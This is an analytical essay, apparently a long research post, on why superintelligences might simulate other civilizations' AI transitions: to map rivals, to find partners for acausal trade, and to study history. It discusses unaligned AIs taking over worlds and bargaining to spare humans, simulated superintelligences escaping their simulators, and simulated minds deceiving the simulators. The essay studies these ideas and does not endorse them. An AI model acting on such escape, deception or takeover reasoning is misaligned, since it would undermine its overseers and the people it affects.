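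Even knowing the rival's exact odds of defecting may not be enough. A follow-up paper by Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, considers a simulator who learns these odds but not what the rival will actually do. In this version, Alice and Bob each gain $20,000 if Bob's robot cooperates, Alice loses $100,000 if it defects, and simulation costs her $2,000. Once she has paid for the simulation, she will trust any robot that cooperates more than about 83% of the time, so Bob has no reason to make his robot cooperate much more often than that. At that rate, Alice's expected gain doesn't cover the $2,000, so she doesn't simulate, and in the only equilibrium she walks away.

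Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can also choose to trust Bob partially, which reduces both her profit and her possible loss, and the robot cannot tell which option she has chosen. Bob then has to offer a robot that cooperates about 88% of the time, or Alice will switch to partial trust. A superintelligence might do something similar by opening only part of its border. However, Kovařík and colleagues also prove that learning the odds does not help in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting. This result applies to a rival that can inspect the defences before deciding whether to attack.

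Sampling has another weakness, because a superintelligence would meet only the AIs that expand, and these are not typical of the AIs that civilizations build. Hanson and colleagues leave open how many civilizations stay quiet for each one that becomes grabby. If a thousand did, nearly all runs would end with an AI that the simulator would never meet, so it would need far more runs to learn about those it might meet.

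### Are a rival's ancestors worth studying?

A sceptic might say that the simulator should ignore the rival's ancestors and concentrate on general strength. Wim Naudé recommends something like this for humanity in a discussion paper on AI and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens. He proposes developing AI faster and keeping the economy growing until we can expand into the galaxy. He also wants more research on the paradox, which would help to show whether rivals exist and wouldn't require simulating their histories.

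Game theory could supply much of the rest. In *The Demiurge’s Older Brother* (2017), a short story on the blog Slate Star Codex, a new superintelligence realizes that an older one would see it as a nuisance and destroy it. It cannot win a war, but it could build weapons that would do its rival immense damage, so it looks for a way to negotiate a conditional surrender. It reasons from very general premises, mainly that the older superintelligence has values to maximize and would rather avoid the damage, and doesn't need to know what kind of creatures built its rival.

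General reasoning is less helpful when the outcome depends on how a particular rival weighs gains and losses. A threat to make a region of space useless would deter an AI that wants as much space as possible, but might not deter one that cares only about its home galaxy. Values matter even more for bargaining, because the best agreements give each side what it wants most. Two AIs that meet at a border could tell each other what they value, but either might gain by lying. The simulator could use the distribution of values in its simulations to judge which claims are plausible. This gives it a reason to study rivals even if it has already decided to defend itself. It would lose this reason if superintelligences' values converge whatever their origins, because there would be no variation to sample.

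Modelling rivals also has risks. *distant SIs*, a page from the AI alignment site Arbital, advises against letting an AI think about alien civilizations unless we are extremely confident that it is robust and has the right values. One reason is the danger Miller and Turchin saw, that a simulated superintelligence might escape. Another is that the AI might mistreat conscious minds while modelling them. *distant SIs* adds that no known immediate problem requires such modelling. This advice concerns AIs that humans might build, and a mature superintelligence may be better at containing what it simulates. Even so, the risk of escape is a reason for it to use general methods where they are good enough.

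The most serious doubt is whether a rival would still resemble the AI that its makers built. Hanson and colleagues expect civilizations to expand partly because of selection, in which the groups best at colonizing new territory spread more or less regardless of their motives. If a superintelligence's descendants competed for hundreds of millions of years, those at the frontier would be whatever expands best, and the history of the original species would explain little about them. But a superintelligence has a strong reason to prevent such drift, because descendants with other goals would not pursue its own. Origins are therefore a good guide only to rivals that stay unified rather than splitting into competing branches. Miller and Turchin's simulator, which stops before the superintelligence runs, would have to predict which of these happens.

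## Finding partners for acausal trade

A superintelligence might also want to learn about agents it will never meet. It cannot fight them, or trade with them in the ordinary way, because nothing it makes will ever reach them. But it may still care what happens where they live. For example, an AI that wants the universe to contain as much art as possible would value art made by a superintelligence too far away to exchange signals with it. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argued that agents in a large enough universe can gain by taking one another's values into account, even though they never interact. *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, a later introduction, calls this idea "evidential cooperation in large worlds."

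### How the trade would work

Suppose two superintelligences, A and B, can never affect each other. A can use its spare resources to make either 10 units of what it values or 15 units of what B values, and B has the same choice with the roles swapped. This could happen if each had already done the easy work towards its own goal. Oesterheld imagines one agent who wants only to reduce suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left, and another who wants interesting art and lives in a world with plenty of art and a lot of suffering.

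If A and B each work for themselves, each gets 10 units of what it wants. If each works for the other, each gets 15. Neither can send goods, check what the other did or punish it for cheating, so A has to reason like this:

1. Agents like B probably exist somewhere.
2. They value certain things, and A can make those things.
3. They are reasoning about agents like A in the same way, and will make what A values only if they expect A to make what they value.
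4. So A should make what B values, though it will never see what it gets in return.

If B reciprocates with probability p, A expects 15p units from working for B and 10 from working for itself, so it gains by trading when p exceeds 2/3. This assumes that B would do nothing for A if A did nothing for B. If B would instead help with probability 90% when A helps and 40% when A doesn't, A expects 13.5 units from working for B and 16 from working for itself. A therefore has less reason to trade with a partner that might help it anyway.

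Step 3 requires a link between two decisions when neither causes the other. B might model A well enough to predict A's choice. Or A and B might reason so similarly that A's choice is evidence about B's. Oesterheld illustrates the second kind with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike must each choose, without communicating, whether to give $2 to each of the others or take $5 for themselves. Taking leaves you $5 better off whatever the others do, but each person gets $38 if everyone gives and only $5 if everyone takes.

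Suppose that deciding to give raises your probability that each of the others gives by an amount d. Giving then brings you an extra 38d dollars on average, so it is better than taking the $5 when d exceeds about 13%. The link between decisions can be much weaker than the one A and B need, because each person who gives helps 19 others. Someone who thinks only the causal effects of a decision matter will still take the $5, and a superintelligence that reasoned this way would have little use for trading partners it could never affect.

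### What the simulations would be for

Transition simulations could help A estimate p, the probability that B reciprocates. B reciprocates only if it exists, A has understood B's values, and B is disposed to return the favour. If each of these has a 90% chance given the ones before, p is about 73% and A should trade, but if each has an 85% chance, p is about 61% and A should not.

Suppose A knows of two kinds of AI, one that wants gold obelisks and one that wants paperclips. One kind reciprocates 90% of the time and the other 10%, but A doesn't know which is which. Making either product therefore gives A an even chance of a 15-unit return, for an expected value of 7.5, so A works for itself instead and gets 10. If simulations showed that the obelisk builders were the reliable ones, A could make obelisks and expect 13.5.

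To learn this, A would have to see how the simulated AIs make decisions. The simulator Miller and Turchin describe stops before the superintelligence runs, so it would learn less about how the AI makes decisions than about its likely goals. A would also want to know whether such AIs study agents like A, because even a willing partner cannot provide what A values without working out what that is.

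A could also learn too much about B. If similar reasoning is the only link between them, A's own choice gives it no new evidence about B once A knows what B decides. Hofstadter called cooperation between agents who reason alike "superrationality". Oesterheld thinks it matters less in everyday life partly because we usually have other evidence about what people will do. He favours "updateless" agents, which follow the policy that would have seemed best before they received their evidence. An agent that isn't updateless might do better to study what others value and avoid finding out what they choose.

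### One partner or a whole population

Tallinn's simulator searches for individual minds worth talking to. The young superintelligence in *The Demiurge's Older Brother* also deals with a single partner, a model of the oldest superintelligence in the universe, which it runs in a sealed-off part of its own mind. The model points out that the oldest superintelligence could not have known it was the oldest when it first woke. It describes two civilizations a thousand light-years apart, each about to build an AI. Neither AI can tell on waking whether the other has a head start. If each commits to protecting the other's values if it turns out to be the stronger one, both go from an even chance of annihilation to near-certain survival.

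This bargain doesn't require a survey of civilizations. The young superintelligence also expects to meet the older one eventually, so it is forecasting an ordinary negotiation, which A and B will never have.

The agents in Oesterheld's paper need to know how values are distributed among the cooperators, but they do not need to single out a partner. He argues that to get the full benefit of cooperation, they should all maximize the same weighted sum of their utility functions, which measure how much each agent wants each outcome. An agent should help even cooperators that can do nothing for it, because the help it receives may come from agents it cannot benefit.

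Oesterheld gives five conditions for taking part. A cooperator must care about the state of the world as well as its own actions and experiences, and it must care about regions where other cooperators live. Others must be able to work out its values and have the power to serve them. The exchange must also leave everyone better off. An AI that wants only a high number in its own reward register fails the second condition, because nobody in another universe can change that number. If A learned from transition simulations that most AIs were like this, it would know it had few partners.

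Oesterheld is cautiously optimistic that we can learn about distant agents' values. He thinks we can get at least weak evidence, mainly from evolutionary psychology and the study of how cultures evolve, and he expects our smarter descendants to do better. He points out that people help one another all the time even though they can't describe their own values in detail. A trader also has an easier task than someone trying to give an AI the values of one species, because the trader only has to benefit many cooperators, whoever they are.

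How accurately the trader must estimate others' values depends on how those values are distributed. A slightly wrong estimate may benefit nobody if values form small clusters with empty space between them, but it benefits a slightly different group if they fill a compact region. Oesterheld suspects that a large multiverse fills in many of the gaps we see on Earth. For example, few people on Earth hold a mixture of the Bible's moral views and the Quran's, but if history had gone slightly differently, the Bible might have required fasting during Ramadan.

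His methods suit values that evolved. Paperclip maximization falls in the empty space on his purely illustrative map of clustered values. Miller and Turchin think civilizations often produce AIs with such values. If they are right, evolutionary psychology would describe the makers of these AIs but not the AIs that replaced them. A trader would then have much more reason to follow simulated histories through the AI transition.

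### An AI that asks what other AIs want

The "Hail Mary" approach, which the *Updating* post mentions as a reason for urgent simulation, comes from Bostrom's *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (2014). In one version, an AI looks for alien superintelligences in its model of the world, predicts what program each would send if it received a message describing the AI's situation, and acts on those predictions. The AI never sends the message, so the approach depends on how well it can predict the replies.

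Some aliens would ask for things that are bad for us. Bostrom suggests combining many replies, or filtering for AIs that are more likely to be friendly to humans. He would also count only AIs that arose independently, since otherwise an alien AI could gain influence by copying itself. Simulated histories could help by showing which kinds of civilization produce friendly AIs and which AIs were created by other AIs.

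A second version uses acausal trade. The programmers give their AI a desire for something that it cannot make everywhere itself but that others can make with very few resources. For example, it might want a particular one-megabyte file, which Bostrom calls a cookie, to exist in every region of the universe. Alien AIs would produce cookies in exchange for influence over our AI, and those that cared about us could use that influence to have it help people on Earth.

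He defines the AI's utility, leaving out a tiny extra term, as

U = U₁ × (1 + γU₂)

where U₁ measures its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of independent alien AIs that make a cookie, and γ sets how much the cookies matter. In his example, a paperclip maximizer controls 10^11 galaxies and γ is 0.1. Bostrom says it would give up 10^9 galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. Starting from no cookies, the formula actually gives about 10^8, because the extra point multiplies its utility by only 1.001. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1% of the gain, that 1% of them have some human-friendly values, and that those values have 1% of the influence within that group. This leaves humans a hundred galaxies, where he has a thousand.

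The aliens still have to guess the recipe. Bostrom wants one that superintelligences could easily work out but human-level civilizations could not. The aliens don't have to guess it exactly, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different files. A civilization that wants trading partners can make its AI's wishes easy to guess, which reduces the need for others to simulate its history. This works only for civilizations that plan for such trade, and the AIs that others build by accident would remain hard to predict.

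### Would the guesses find real agents?

Matolcsi (2024) made a more concrete proposal in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. If humanity builds an aligned superintelligence, it should run many simulations of societies about to build human-level AI. Whenever an unaligned AI takes over a simulated world and commits to leaving the humans alone, the simulators should give it ten real planets. An AI that takes over in base reality will not know whether it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to spare the humans.

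Sparing the humans gains the AI ten planets if it is being simulated and loses it one planet if it isn't. An AI that values every planet equally should spare them if it thinks the chance that it is in such a simulation exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. Matolcsi regards this as basically an acausal trade between worlds where humans succeed and worlds where they fail. Unlike transition simulations, which are run to learn, these simulations are run to create an incentive. Matolcsi would prefer the simulated humans to be non-conscious, or actors from outside the simulation, if the AI would not notice.

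The AI theorist Nate Soares, whose objections Matolcsi quotes, thinks the successful humans would not know which AIs to trade with. He supposes that perhaps 1% of humanity's possible futures go well, 1% end in paperclips, 1% in giant gold obelisks, and so on. The survivors would struggle to work out which AIs killed humanity in the other futures, and if they divided their offer among every conceivable AI, each share would be too small to influence any real one.

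In the comments under the post, a critic developed this objection using a box of gas. Suppose the gas started in one corner and has since spread through the box. It is easy to invent a plausible arrangement of the molecules, but extremely hard to invent one that, like the real one, would return to the corner if time ran backwards. Likewise, plausible AIs may vastly outnumber the ones that real histories produce.

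One reply was that the AI only has to be unable to tell whether it is simulated. In one example, a real AI wants paperclips and a simulated one wants corkscrews. Each knows that one of them is simulated, but not which, and both have heard the ten-planet offer. Both should give up a planet, although nobody has simulated anything like the real one. The critic answered that a real AI could examine its own details and conclude that simulators guessing among so many possibilities would almost never have simulated an AI like it. But that AI may be no better than the simulators at telling which kinds of AI real histories produce, in which case its details are not evidence about whether it is simulated.

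The other reply was that the successful humans could sample from the outcomes that actually occur. Suppose a thousand kinds of unaligned AI are equally common, as many civilizations succeed as fail, and each unaligned AI gives up one planet. If each successful civilization picks one kind at random and gives it ten planets, every kind receives an average of ten planets for each planet it gives up. With a million equally common kinds, each would receive planets a thousandth as often but also arise a thousandth as often, so the ratio would stay the same.

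This answers the objection that there are too many kinds, but errors in the sampling still matter. At ten planets for one, the deal breaks even when nine picks in ten are wasted. If the successful civilizations chose among a million kinds of which only a thousand ever arise, each real kind would receive only a hundredth of a planet for every planet it gave up. The gas example suggests how to avoid such waste. Starting with compressed gas and running the physics forward produces an arrangement with the right kind of past. Similarly, a simulator that started from realistic early conditions would get more realistic AIs than one that made up a plausible present, though each run would need more computation.

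Soares also doubts that enough civilizations succeed. He estimates that if success from here requires 75 lucky coin flips, the civilizations that succeed could not secure even one star for those that fail by trading away all their matter. Matolcsi replies that the relevant odds are those of civilizations roughly like ours, which might have had a better chance starting from 200 years ago. Better odds would help the trade, but starting the simulations 200 years earlier would also mean computing more history.

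### Bargains among possible winners

A related proposal on LessWrong extends the bargain to everyone who might have won control of Earth. A paperclip maximizer that seems to have won can't be sure its victory is real, because humanity or any other contender, had it won, might later have simulated this decisive moment many times. The AI offers to preserve Earth and give humanity a small share of everything else, if humanity would give paperclip maximizers some distant galaxies in the worlds where humans seem to have won. Humans about to win could reason the same way.

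To set fair terms, the winner needs to know how likely each contender was to win and what each would have accepted. It could find out by rerunning the contest, which would mean simulating its own history rather than those of aliens. One commenter thought simulation was unnecessary, since the same bargain could hold between different branches of a quantum multiverse. The commenter also pointed out that an AI has far more influence if it is in base reality, so it might act as if it were there even when it is probably simulated.

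The bargain is more attractive to an agent that values each additional galaxy less than the last. Bostrom (2024) writes in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* that humans would much rather be certain of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would be indifferent between the two, so it would have no reason to trade just to reduce its risk, though it might still accept a trade that gave it more galaxies on average.

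### Shared norms instead of separate deals

Simulation is an awkward way to reach an agreement. If A simulates B while B is simulating A, each simulation contains another and the computation may never end. Proofs can avoid this regress. Let x be the statement that A and B both cooperate, and suppose each is built to cooperate if it can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". A result called Payor's lemma shows that both will cooperate:

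1. If x is true, the quoted statement is true as well, so any proof of x can be turned into a proof of the quoted statement.
2. A proof of the quoted statement makes both agents cooperate, which makes x true.
3. So if x is provable, x is true. This is the quoted statement, and we have just proved it.
4. The agents can find the same proof, so they cooperate.

Neither agent has to simulate the other, but each must know how the other decides. Agent A also can't learn from the proof which goods agent B wants.

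Some writers would replace most individual bargains with norms that a wide range of civilizations could accept. These would likely be norms about boundaries, such as getting a civilization's consent before entering its territory. An agent could discover them with little or no simulation by asking what other reflective agents would endorse, much as moral philosophers do.

Bostrom's paper on the cosmic host develops a similar idea. The cosmic host is the entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, and it may include superintelligences, simulators or gods. Its members might coordinate by modelling one another's choices, and we might have moral and prudential reasons to respect their norms. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out those norms.

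It might still need a survey to do so. Bostrom leaves open whether the norms would give every civilization equal weight or give more weight to those with more energy or computing power. In the second case, knowing how common each goal is would not be enough. He also suggests that, for all we know, nearly all failures to align AI might produce AIs with the same goal. A few simulations could then reveal almost as much about civilizations that fail to align AI as a billion would.

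A 2026 critique of the cosmic host questions whether such different minds would reason alike. If civilizations use very different decision procedures, their choices will be only weakly correlated. The argument also requires them to be rational in roughly our sense, to coordinate over vast distances, and to have stable preferences about the whole cosmos. Their norms must give us reasons to follow them, and a superintelligence must be able to discover those norms. The critique adds that reasoning and simulation may not be enough to establish whether a cosmic host exists. Simulations could show how often a planet like ours produces a certain kind of AI, but astronomers would still have to find out how many such planets there are.

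Following norms of restraint requires the least information about a trading partner. A superintelligence can leave another's territory alone without knowing what the other wants, but it cannot deliberately produce something the other wants without that knowledge. The case for simulating civilizations to find trading partners therefore depends on the gains from producing things for them, beyond what agents gain from leaving one another alone.

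### Would there be enough partners?

Acausal trade may fail for practical reasons even if the theory is sound. Agents may be so unusual that none can guess which others exist. Their goals may conflict, or they may disagree about how to divide the gains fairly. Their makers may have designed them not to trade with agents they cannot observe, perhaps to protect them from extortion.

Each missing partner also gives the others less reason to contribute. Suppose every member of a network contributes one unit for each other member. A hundred members contribute 9,900 units, but fifty contribute only 2,450. Halving the membership cuts the total to about a quarter because each remaining member also contributes about half as much.

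A very large universe might contain enough suitable agents to make trade worthwhile. But a superintelligence would know its partners only through its own models, and a systematic error in those models could lead it to devote resources to agents that don't exist. It would get no feedback from its partners, so it would have to find such errors before it began to trade.

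## Historical study, and why an AI would begin with its own past

A superintelligence cannot check its models of distant civilizations directly, but it can check them against the AI transition that produced it, which it knows well. This gives it a practical reason to study history, even if it cares only about rivals and trading partners. It might also be curious about the past for its own sake. But a commenter on *Are we so good to simulate*, a LessWrong post about the simulation argument, asked what use there would be in simulating the run-up to one's own AI transition, and could not remember a good argument for it. Whether a good argument exists depends on what the simulator wants to learn.

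### Three uses of history

A simulator might want to reconstruct what happened, to learn what could have happened instead, or to learn what happens to civilizations in general.

Most people who imagine simulators picture them reconstructing the past. *If we live in a simulation, what does that imply?* presents the common argument that because we already simulate our ancestors' lives in games such as Civilization, our descendants will probably want to simulate ours. In *Historical Simulations*, the legal scholar Peter Jenkins (2006) argued that a future society would very likely have the ability and motivation to create large numbers of completely realistic historical simulations. He named four uses for them in a mailing-list message, *comments on ethical & legal issues of simulation?*: reflective nostalgia, historical research, testing new forms of AI, and backing up civilization in dangerous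 times. Nostalgia and backup both require simulating the history that really occurred, though nostalgic simulators might run that same history many times.

A commenter on *Our Reality* suggested that an aligned AI might simulate all of human history exactly to resurrect the dead. Gaps in the records would complicate this. If they left just twenty yes-or-no facts open, the AI would have about a million possible pasts to try. But it could stop simulating a past as soon as it contradicted a document, and end the search once it found a good match.

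*Are we so good to simulate* argues that simulating our history may require very few resources and still never happen, because a civilization with finite resources will do only a few of the astronomically many things that require so little. One reply was that even a few simulations would be enough to contain most people with our experiences. If simulators reran our history faithfully three times, three quarters of those people would be in simulations.

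To learn what could have happened instead, a superintelligence would have to simulate many more histories. Human historians can only argue about such questions, and E. H. Carr dismissed them as parlour games. *Past futures*, an article on history in computer games, suggests that historians have neglected simulation because nobody can change the past or extend it into the future. Philosophers have been more sympathetic. Nolan, in *Why historians (and everyone else) should care about counterfactuals*, defends eight reasons to care about what would have happened if something had been different. Four of them hold even if we can't tell which counterfactual claims are true, so those four give a superintelligence little reason to find out.

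*Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History* (2014) defends using counterfactual questions to weigh causes, which does require answering them. It also notes that historians who compare possible outcomes often give no criteria, as if they had special intuitions about which was more likely. A simulator could count how often each outcome occurs. Suppose it reruns a century 1,000 times with a certain treaty and 1,000 times without it, and aligned AIs result in 400 of the runs with the treaty and 250 of the runs without. The treaty then raised the chance of an aligned AI by 15 percentage points. Ten such events, each of which could happen or not, have 1,024 combinations, so testing every combination 1,000 times would take about a million runs.

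Answering questions about civilizations in general also requires many simulated histories, and they have to differ in more than one detail, such as a treaty. The Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* proposes using research simulations to study topics including value change, consciousness, and the Fermi paradox. Rerunning the twentieth century a billion times would teach a superintelligence a lot about how human values change under pressure, but very little about how often intelligent species survive long enough to build AI.

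Jenkins expected simulators to end their runs when simulation technology became widely available, which he put at about 2050, to avoid simulations within simulations. Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, argues that a civilization unsure whether it is itself in a simulation has strong reason not to create conscious simulated people, who might create simulations of their own. Nested simulations could exhaust the computers that all the simulations run on, or prompt whoever runs those computers to shut every simulation down. Harris doubts that gathering intelligence would be worth that risk. His argument is weaker against a simulator that stops each run before anyone inside can simulate, so the risk is another reason to stop early.

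### Whose history?

*Dreams of AIXI*, another forum post, sorts possible simulations by who runs them and when. AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that considers every program that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. The post infers from this that simulation is the core of intelligence, that any sufficiently powerful mind would therefore run simulations whatever its goals, and that at the limit these simulations would contain conscious people.

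But the number of programs grows exponentially with their length, as a commenter pointed out, and a universe like ours doesn't have nearly enough memory or time to try them all. There are more programs of 300 bits than atoms in the observable universe. A real superintelligence would have to take shortcuts, and we can't infer from AIXI that those shortcuts would involve simulating anyone.

The post's classification is useful even without that argument. It has three categories:

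- **Posthuman historical:** our descendants recreate their own past.
- **Alien historical:** aliens recreate the past of a civilization such as ours. One reader took this to mean aliens who had met a mature humanity and wanted to know where it came from.
- **Alien future:** aliens find a young civilization and predict what it will do.

The post rules out a posthuman future category as inconsistent, presumably because our future is our descendants' past. It argues that alien forecasts would outnumber alien histories, because a historical simulation is meant to match one past, whereas a forecast explores the results of each action the aliens might take. The first civilization to spread through the galaxy would find many planets with life, predict how life on each would develop, and decide whether to help, redirect or remove it. Since some stars in the Milky Way are nearly three times as old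 as the Sun, the author doubts that we came first, and sees a tentative hint that we live in such a forecast.

The age of the galaxy is weak evidence for this. If civilizations arose in it billions of years ago and at least one spread, we need to explain why Earth looks untouched. The forecasters might leave themselves out of the simulation, but then they would be predicting a future in which they never act, which is only one of the options they need to compare.

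The classification also omits surveys of possible civilizations. Alien forecasts concern planets that the aliens have found, but a superintelligence preparing for rivals beyond its view, or looking for trading partners it can never see, has to simulate civilizations that may not exist anywhere. If we live in an alien forecast, there is probably a real Earth that it is meant to predict. However, as a commenter on *Our Reality* observed, a civilization simulated in a survey may have no original.

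### Learning philosophy from other civilizations

Another comment on that post suggests that the simulators may instead be trying to solve philosophy and want to see how other civilizations approach it.

A superintelligence could have this need because a civilization could become extremely good at engineering while remaining poor at philosophy, and its AIs might too. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, an interview with the computer engineer Wei Dai, discusses the worry that leading AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. Such an AI would have plenty of computing power but good reason to distrust its own conclusions about how to use it.

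The commenter thought other civilizations could help it in three ways. They might supply new ideas about how to do philosophy. They might expose blind spots that the simulators had acquired through accidents of their own history. They might also help answer questions that are partly about civilizations themselves, such as whether all sufficiently advanced ones converge on the same values or decision theory. The commenter found this motive more plausible than mapping rivals, because humans are unlikely to come up with a kind of superintelligence that the simulators haven't already seen or thought of. This reason seems to me the weakest part of the case, because simulators mapping rivals would want to know how common each kind is, including the kinds they already know about.

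One objection was that running vast numbers of worlds full of bad philosophy is a poor way to get good philosophy, and that the simulators could instead share what they know and let us start from there. The reply was that they may fear their own approach is wrong but too attractive to resist once someone has seen it. Analytic and continental philosophers struggle to appreciate each other's work, and it might be better to let separate traditions develop fully before they come into contact. Or perhaps the simulators do help in most runs, but those runs quickly reach dead ends, which leaves people like us in the slower runs without help. This second reply is hard to test because it would fit almost any amount of help or neglect.

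Another participant thought that simulators who allowed so much suffering for the sake of philosophy would be cruel. The commenter answered that some of the suffering might not be real, and that the rest might be justified if it averted a greater disaster caused by a moral blind spot. The commenter conceded that such simulations would be risky if the simulators were wrong about consciousness, a mistake that a civilization bad at philosophy might well make.

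Participants in the discussion under *Are we so good to simulate* argued about whether simulators seeking philosophical answers would need a whole civilization. One asked why they wouldn't simulate a single philosopher instead. A single mind has fewer parts that the simulators don't understand, and a planet on its way to building AI might produce something that could outwit them, perhaps by giving them a false "solution to philosophy". The defender of the idea replied that philosophical progress may be made by civilizations rather than individuals, since philosophers depend on the people around them. An isolated philosopher would also know that he was working for someone else and could try to deceive them, while people who think they are in their own world want the answers for themselves.

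The critic was not convinced, noting that philosophers on Earth already write to persuade others. A cautious simulator could avoid reading the results itself and let only simple programs gather statistics from them. This would help it see whether civilizations converge but would be less useful for finding new ideas. For many questions, it may not need to simulate civilizations at all. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* points out that philosophy is mostly a priori, meaning that it can be done by reasoning without experiments. An AI could try many approaches to a puzzle about decision theory without simulating the history of a species that faced the same puzzle.

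Simulators with this motive would also choose different worlds. The defender would stop each run before anyone built AI, and would prefer civilizations that spend a long time reflecting with biological brains and ordinary language, where the reasoning is easy to follow, over those hurrying towards superintelligence. The proposal therefore implies plenty of simulated pre-AGI history, but gives no reason for simulated people to cluster just before an AI transition.

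### Why simulate humans?

A superintelligence descended from humans would have a very detailed record of one AI transition, its own. If its model of civilizations, started from the world of 1900, hardly ever produced anything like the twentieth century, it would know the model was wrong. It would also want to simulate variations of that past to find out how much its values depended on chance. If it had won control of Earth and wanted to bargain with the other contenders, that would be another reason to simulate these variations.

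A single transition to AI is weak evidence about how often different kinds of AI emerge, though. If one model produces the AI that actually emerged in 30% of runs and another produces it in 60%, the real outcome favours the second model by only two to one. Wars, prices, inventions and the rest of the historical record provide many more tests, but all of them concern the same species.

Suppose that on average half of all AI transitions produce an aligned AI, and that the rate for an individual species typically differs from this average by 20 percentage points. A million reruns of human history would measure the human rate almost perfectly, but that rate would still typically be 20 points off the average. Running a hundred randomly chosen species once each would give an estimate that is typically off by only 5 points. However, a human-descended AI would have to invent most of those species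 using a model it had tested only on Earth, so their values might turn out too human.

It could also simulate versions of its own past that diverge earlier. Harris quotes Bostrom, who describes simulations of a civilization's "evolutionary history (or variations thereof)", and these variations can begin at any point. A simulation that departs from the historical record in 1950 contains people much like us, while one that departs 70 million years ago almost certainly contains no humans, though it may contain some other species that builds AI.

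An alien superintelligence would have no special reason to begin with us. A commenter on *Are we so good to simulate* imagined silicon-based creatures who evolved in sulphuric acid running an experiment with carbon and water out of curiosity. The commenter added that if such creatures did simulate us, we must have been more likely to be picked than most possible worlds, even if we could never learn why. That may be so, but the argument assumes that they picked us.

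The share of runs that simulate humans depends heavily on the simulator's origin. To use invented numbers, a simulator that spreads its runs evenly over a million possible species would devote one run in a million to humans, while one that is descended from humans and spends half its runs on variations on its own past would devote half to them.

A preference for simulating one's own past does not imply that humans are common among all simulated species. Suppose that each of the million species gives rise to equally many superintelligences, which all devote half their runs to their own pasts and spread the other half evenly. Humans still appear in only one run in a million, because only a millionth of the simulators descend from humans and the rest favour other species. But AIs descended from humans would now run half of the simulations containing humans, whereas with an even spread aliens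 would run almost all of them. *Dreams of AIXI* concludes that our simulators are far more likely to be alien if we were not the first to arise. That conclusion would need a further assumption, for example that early civilizations usually stop later ones from producing superintelligences.

Simulators might also give some species more runs than others. Miller and Turchin suggest that wiser species need fewer, because a species that builds only aligned AIs produces a narrower range of AIs, while a reckless species like ours could produce almost any kind. If humans needed a hundred times as many runs as the average species, their share of all runs would rise from one in a million, as in an even survey, to about one in ten thousand.

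## How many runs, and which moments they would contain

A simulator that favours some species still has to decide how many histories to run and how to divide its computation among the parts of each one. These decisions determine how many simulated people there are and when in history they live.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a superintelligence wants to know what share p of civilizations produce an aligned AI. It runs N independent histories and counts the aligned ones. To get a standard error of e, which is roughly how far off the estimate will typically be, it needs

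N = p(1 − p)/e²

If the true share is 30% and the superintelligence wants a standard error of one percentage point, it needs 0.3 × 0.7/0.01² = 2,100 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many.

Estimating how common a rare kind of AI is takes far more runs. If only one civilization in a million produces that kind, an estimate accurate to within one percentage point would be useless. To estimate its share to within 10% of the true value, the superintelligence needs about 10^8 runs, of which about a hundred would produce that kind. Finkel and O'Gorman (2025), in *Boosting Ensembles for Statistics of Tails at Conditionally Optimal Advance Split Times*, make the same calculation for weather. A climate model needs about 10,000 simulated years to estimate the frequency of a once-a-century storm to within 10%, and most of those years contain no such storm.

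Finding a single example is easier, but a million runs would still have a 37% chance of missing a kind of AI that appears in one run in a million on average. The superintelligence would need about three million runs to be 95% sure of seeing one.

A simulator that wants information will eventually have enough of it. In the earlier defence example, the superintelligence thought that either 5% or 30% of rivals were aggressive, and defence was worthwhile above 12.5%. Fifty runs would nearly always be enough to tell which was right, since the superintelligence would expect two or three aggressive AIs in the first case and fifteen in the second. It would gain nothing from more runs after that.

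A superintelligence that can adjust its defences in small steps benefits from every improvement in its estimate, but by less each time. Suppose an error of e wastes S × e² units of its resources, where one unit is the computation needed for one run. The average waste after N runs is then S × p(1 − p)/N, and the runs use N units, so the total is smallest when N = √(S × p(1 − p)). With p at 30% and S at 10^12, that is about 460,000 runs. If S were a hundred times larger, the best number of runs would be only ten times larger. An AI with thousands of galaxies could run a great many simulations, as Miller and Turchin say, but on this model the number worth running grows much more slowly than its resources.

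The demand could still be very large in absolute terms. The superintelligence might want a separate estimate for each of a million species, which would take 2.1 billion runs at 2,100 per species. If only one civilization in a thousand produced an AI that expands, and it cared only about those, it would need a thousand times as many runs. Computing power would hardly limit the number. Even at the top of the corrected range for Bostrom's estimate, one planet-mass computer could run 10^8 human histories in under half an hour, not counting the computation needed to simulate any computers inside them.

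### Sharing a past between runs

These figures assume that the simulator runs every history from the beginning. In Tallinn's tree search, it would instead rewind and branch, running each shared past only once.

Suppose a history has 20 levels and the simulator tries two continuations at each. Suppose also that every segment, meaning the stretch between one branching point and the next, has the same length and population.

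| | Histories run separately | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Endings | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| Segments simulated | 20,971,520 | 2,097,150 |
| Share of segments in the first ten levels | 50% | 0.1% |
| Share of segments in the last level | 5% | 50% |

The tree produces the same number of endings with a tenth of the computation. It also needs little storage, because the simulator can finish one branch before starting the next and save only the branching points along its current path.

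The greater effect is on where simulated people find themselves. If the simulator runs every history separately, their experience is spread evenly over the levels. In the tree, half of it falls in the last level and seven eighths in the last three. With three continuations at each branching point instead of two, the last level would contain two thirds. Tallinn's explanation of our position depends on this concentration of experience near the end.

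### Why not a fraction of a second before?

In the LessWrong discussion of the talk, one commenter objected that we seem too far from the AI transition for this explanation to work. If the simulation is as efficient as possible and the number of simulated people grows exponentially up to the end, we should be a fraction of a second away from superintelligence, rather than years or decades.

How serious this is depends on how fast the tree grows. If the number of histories doubles every d years, the share of simulated moments more than t years before the end is 2^(−t/d), assuming a steady population and a tree with many levels.

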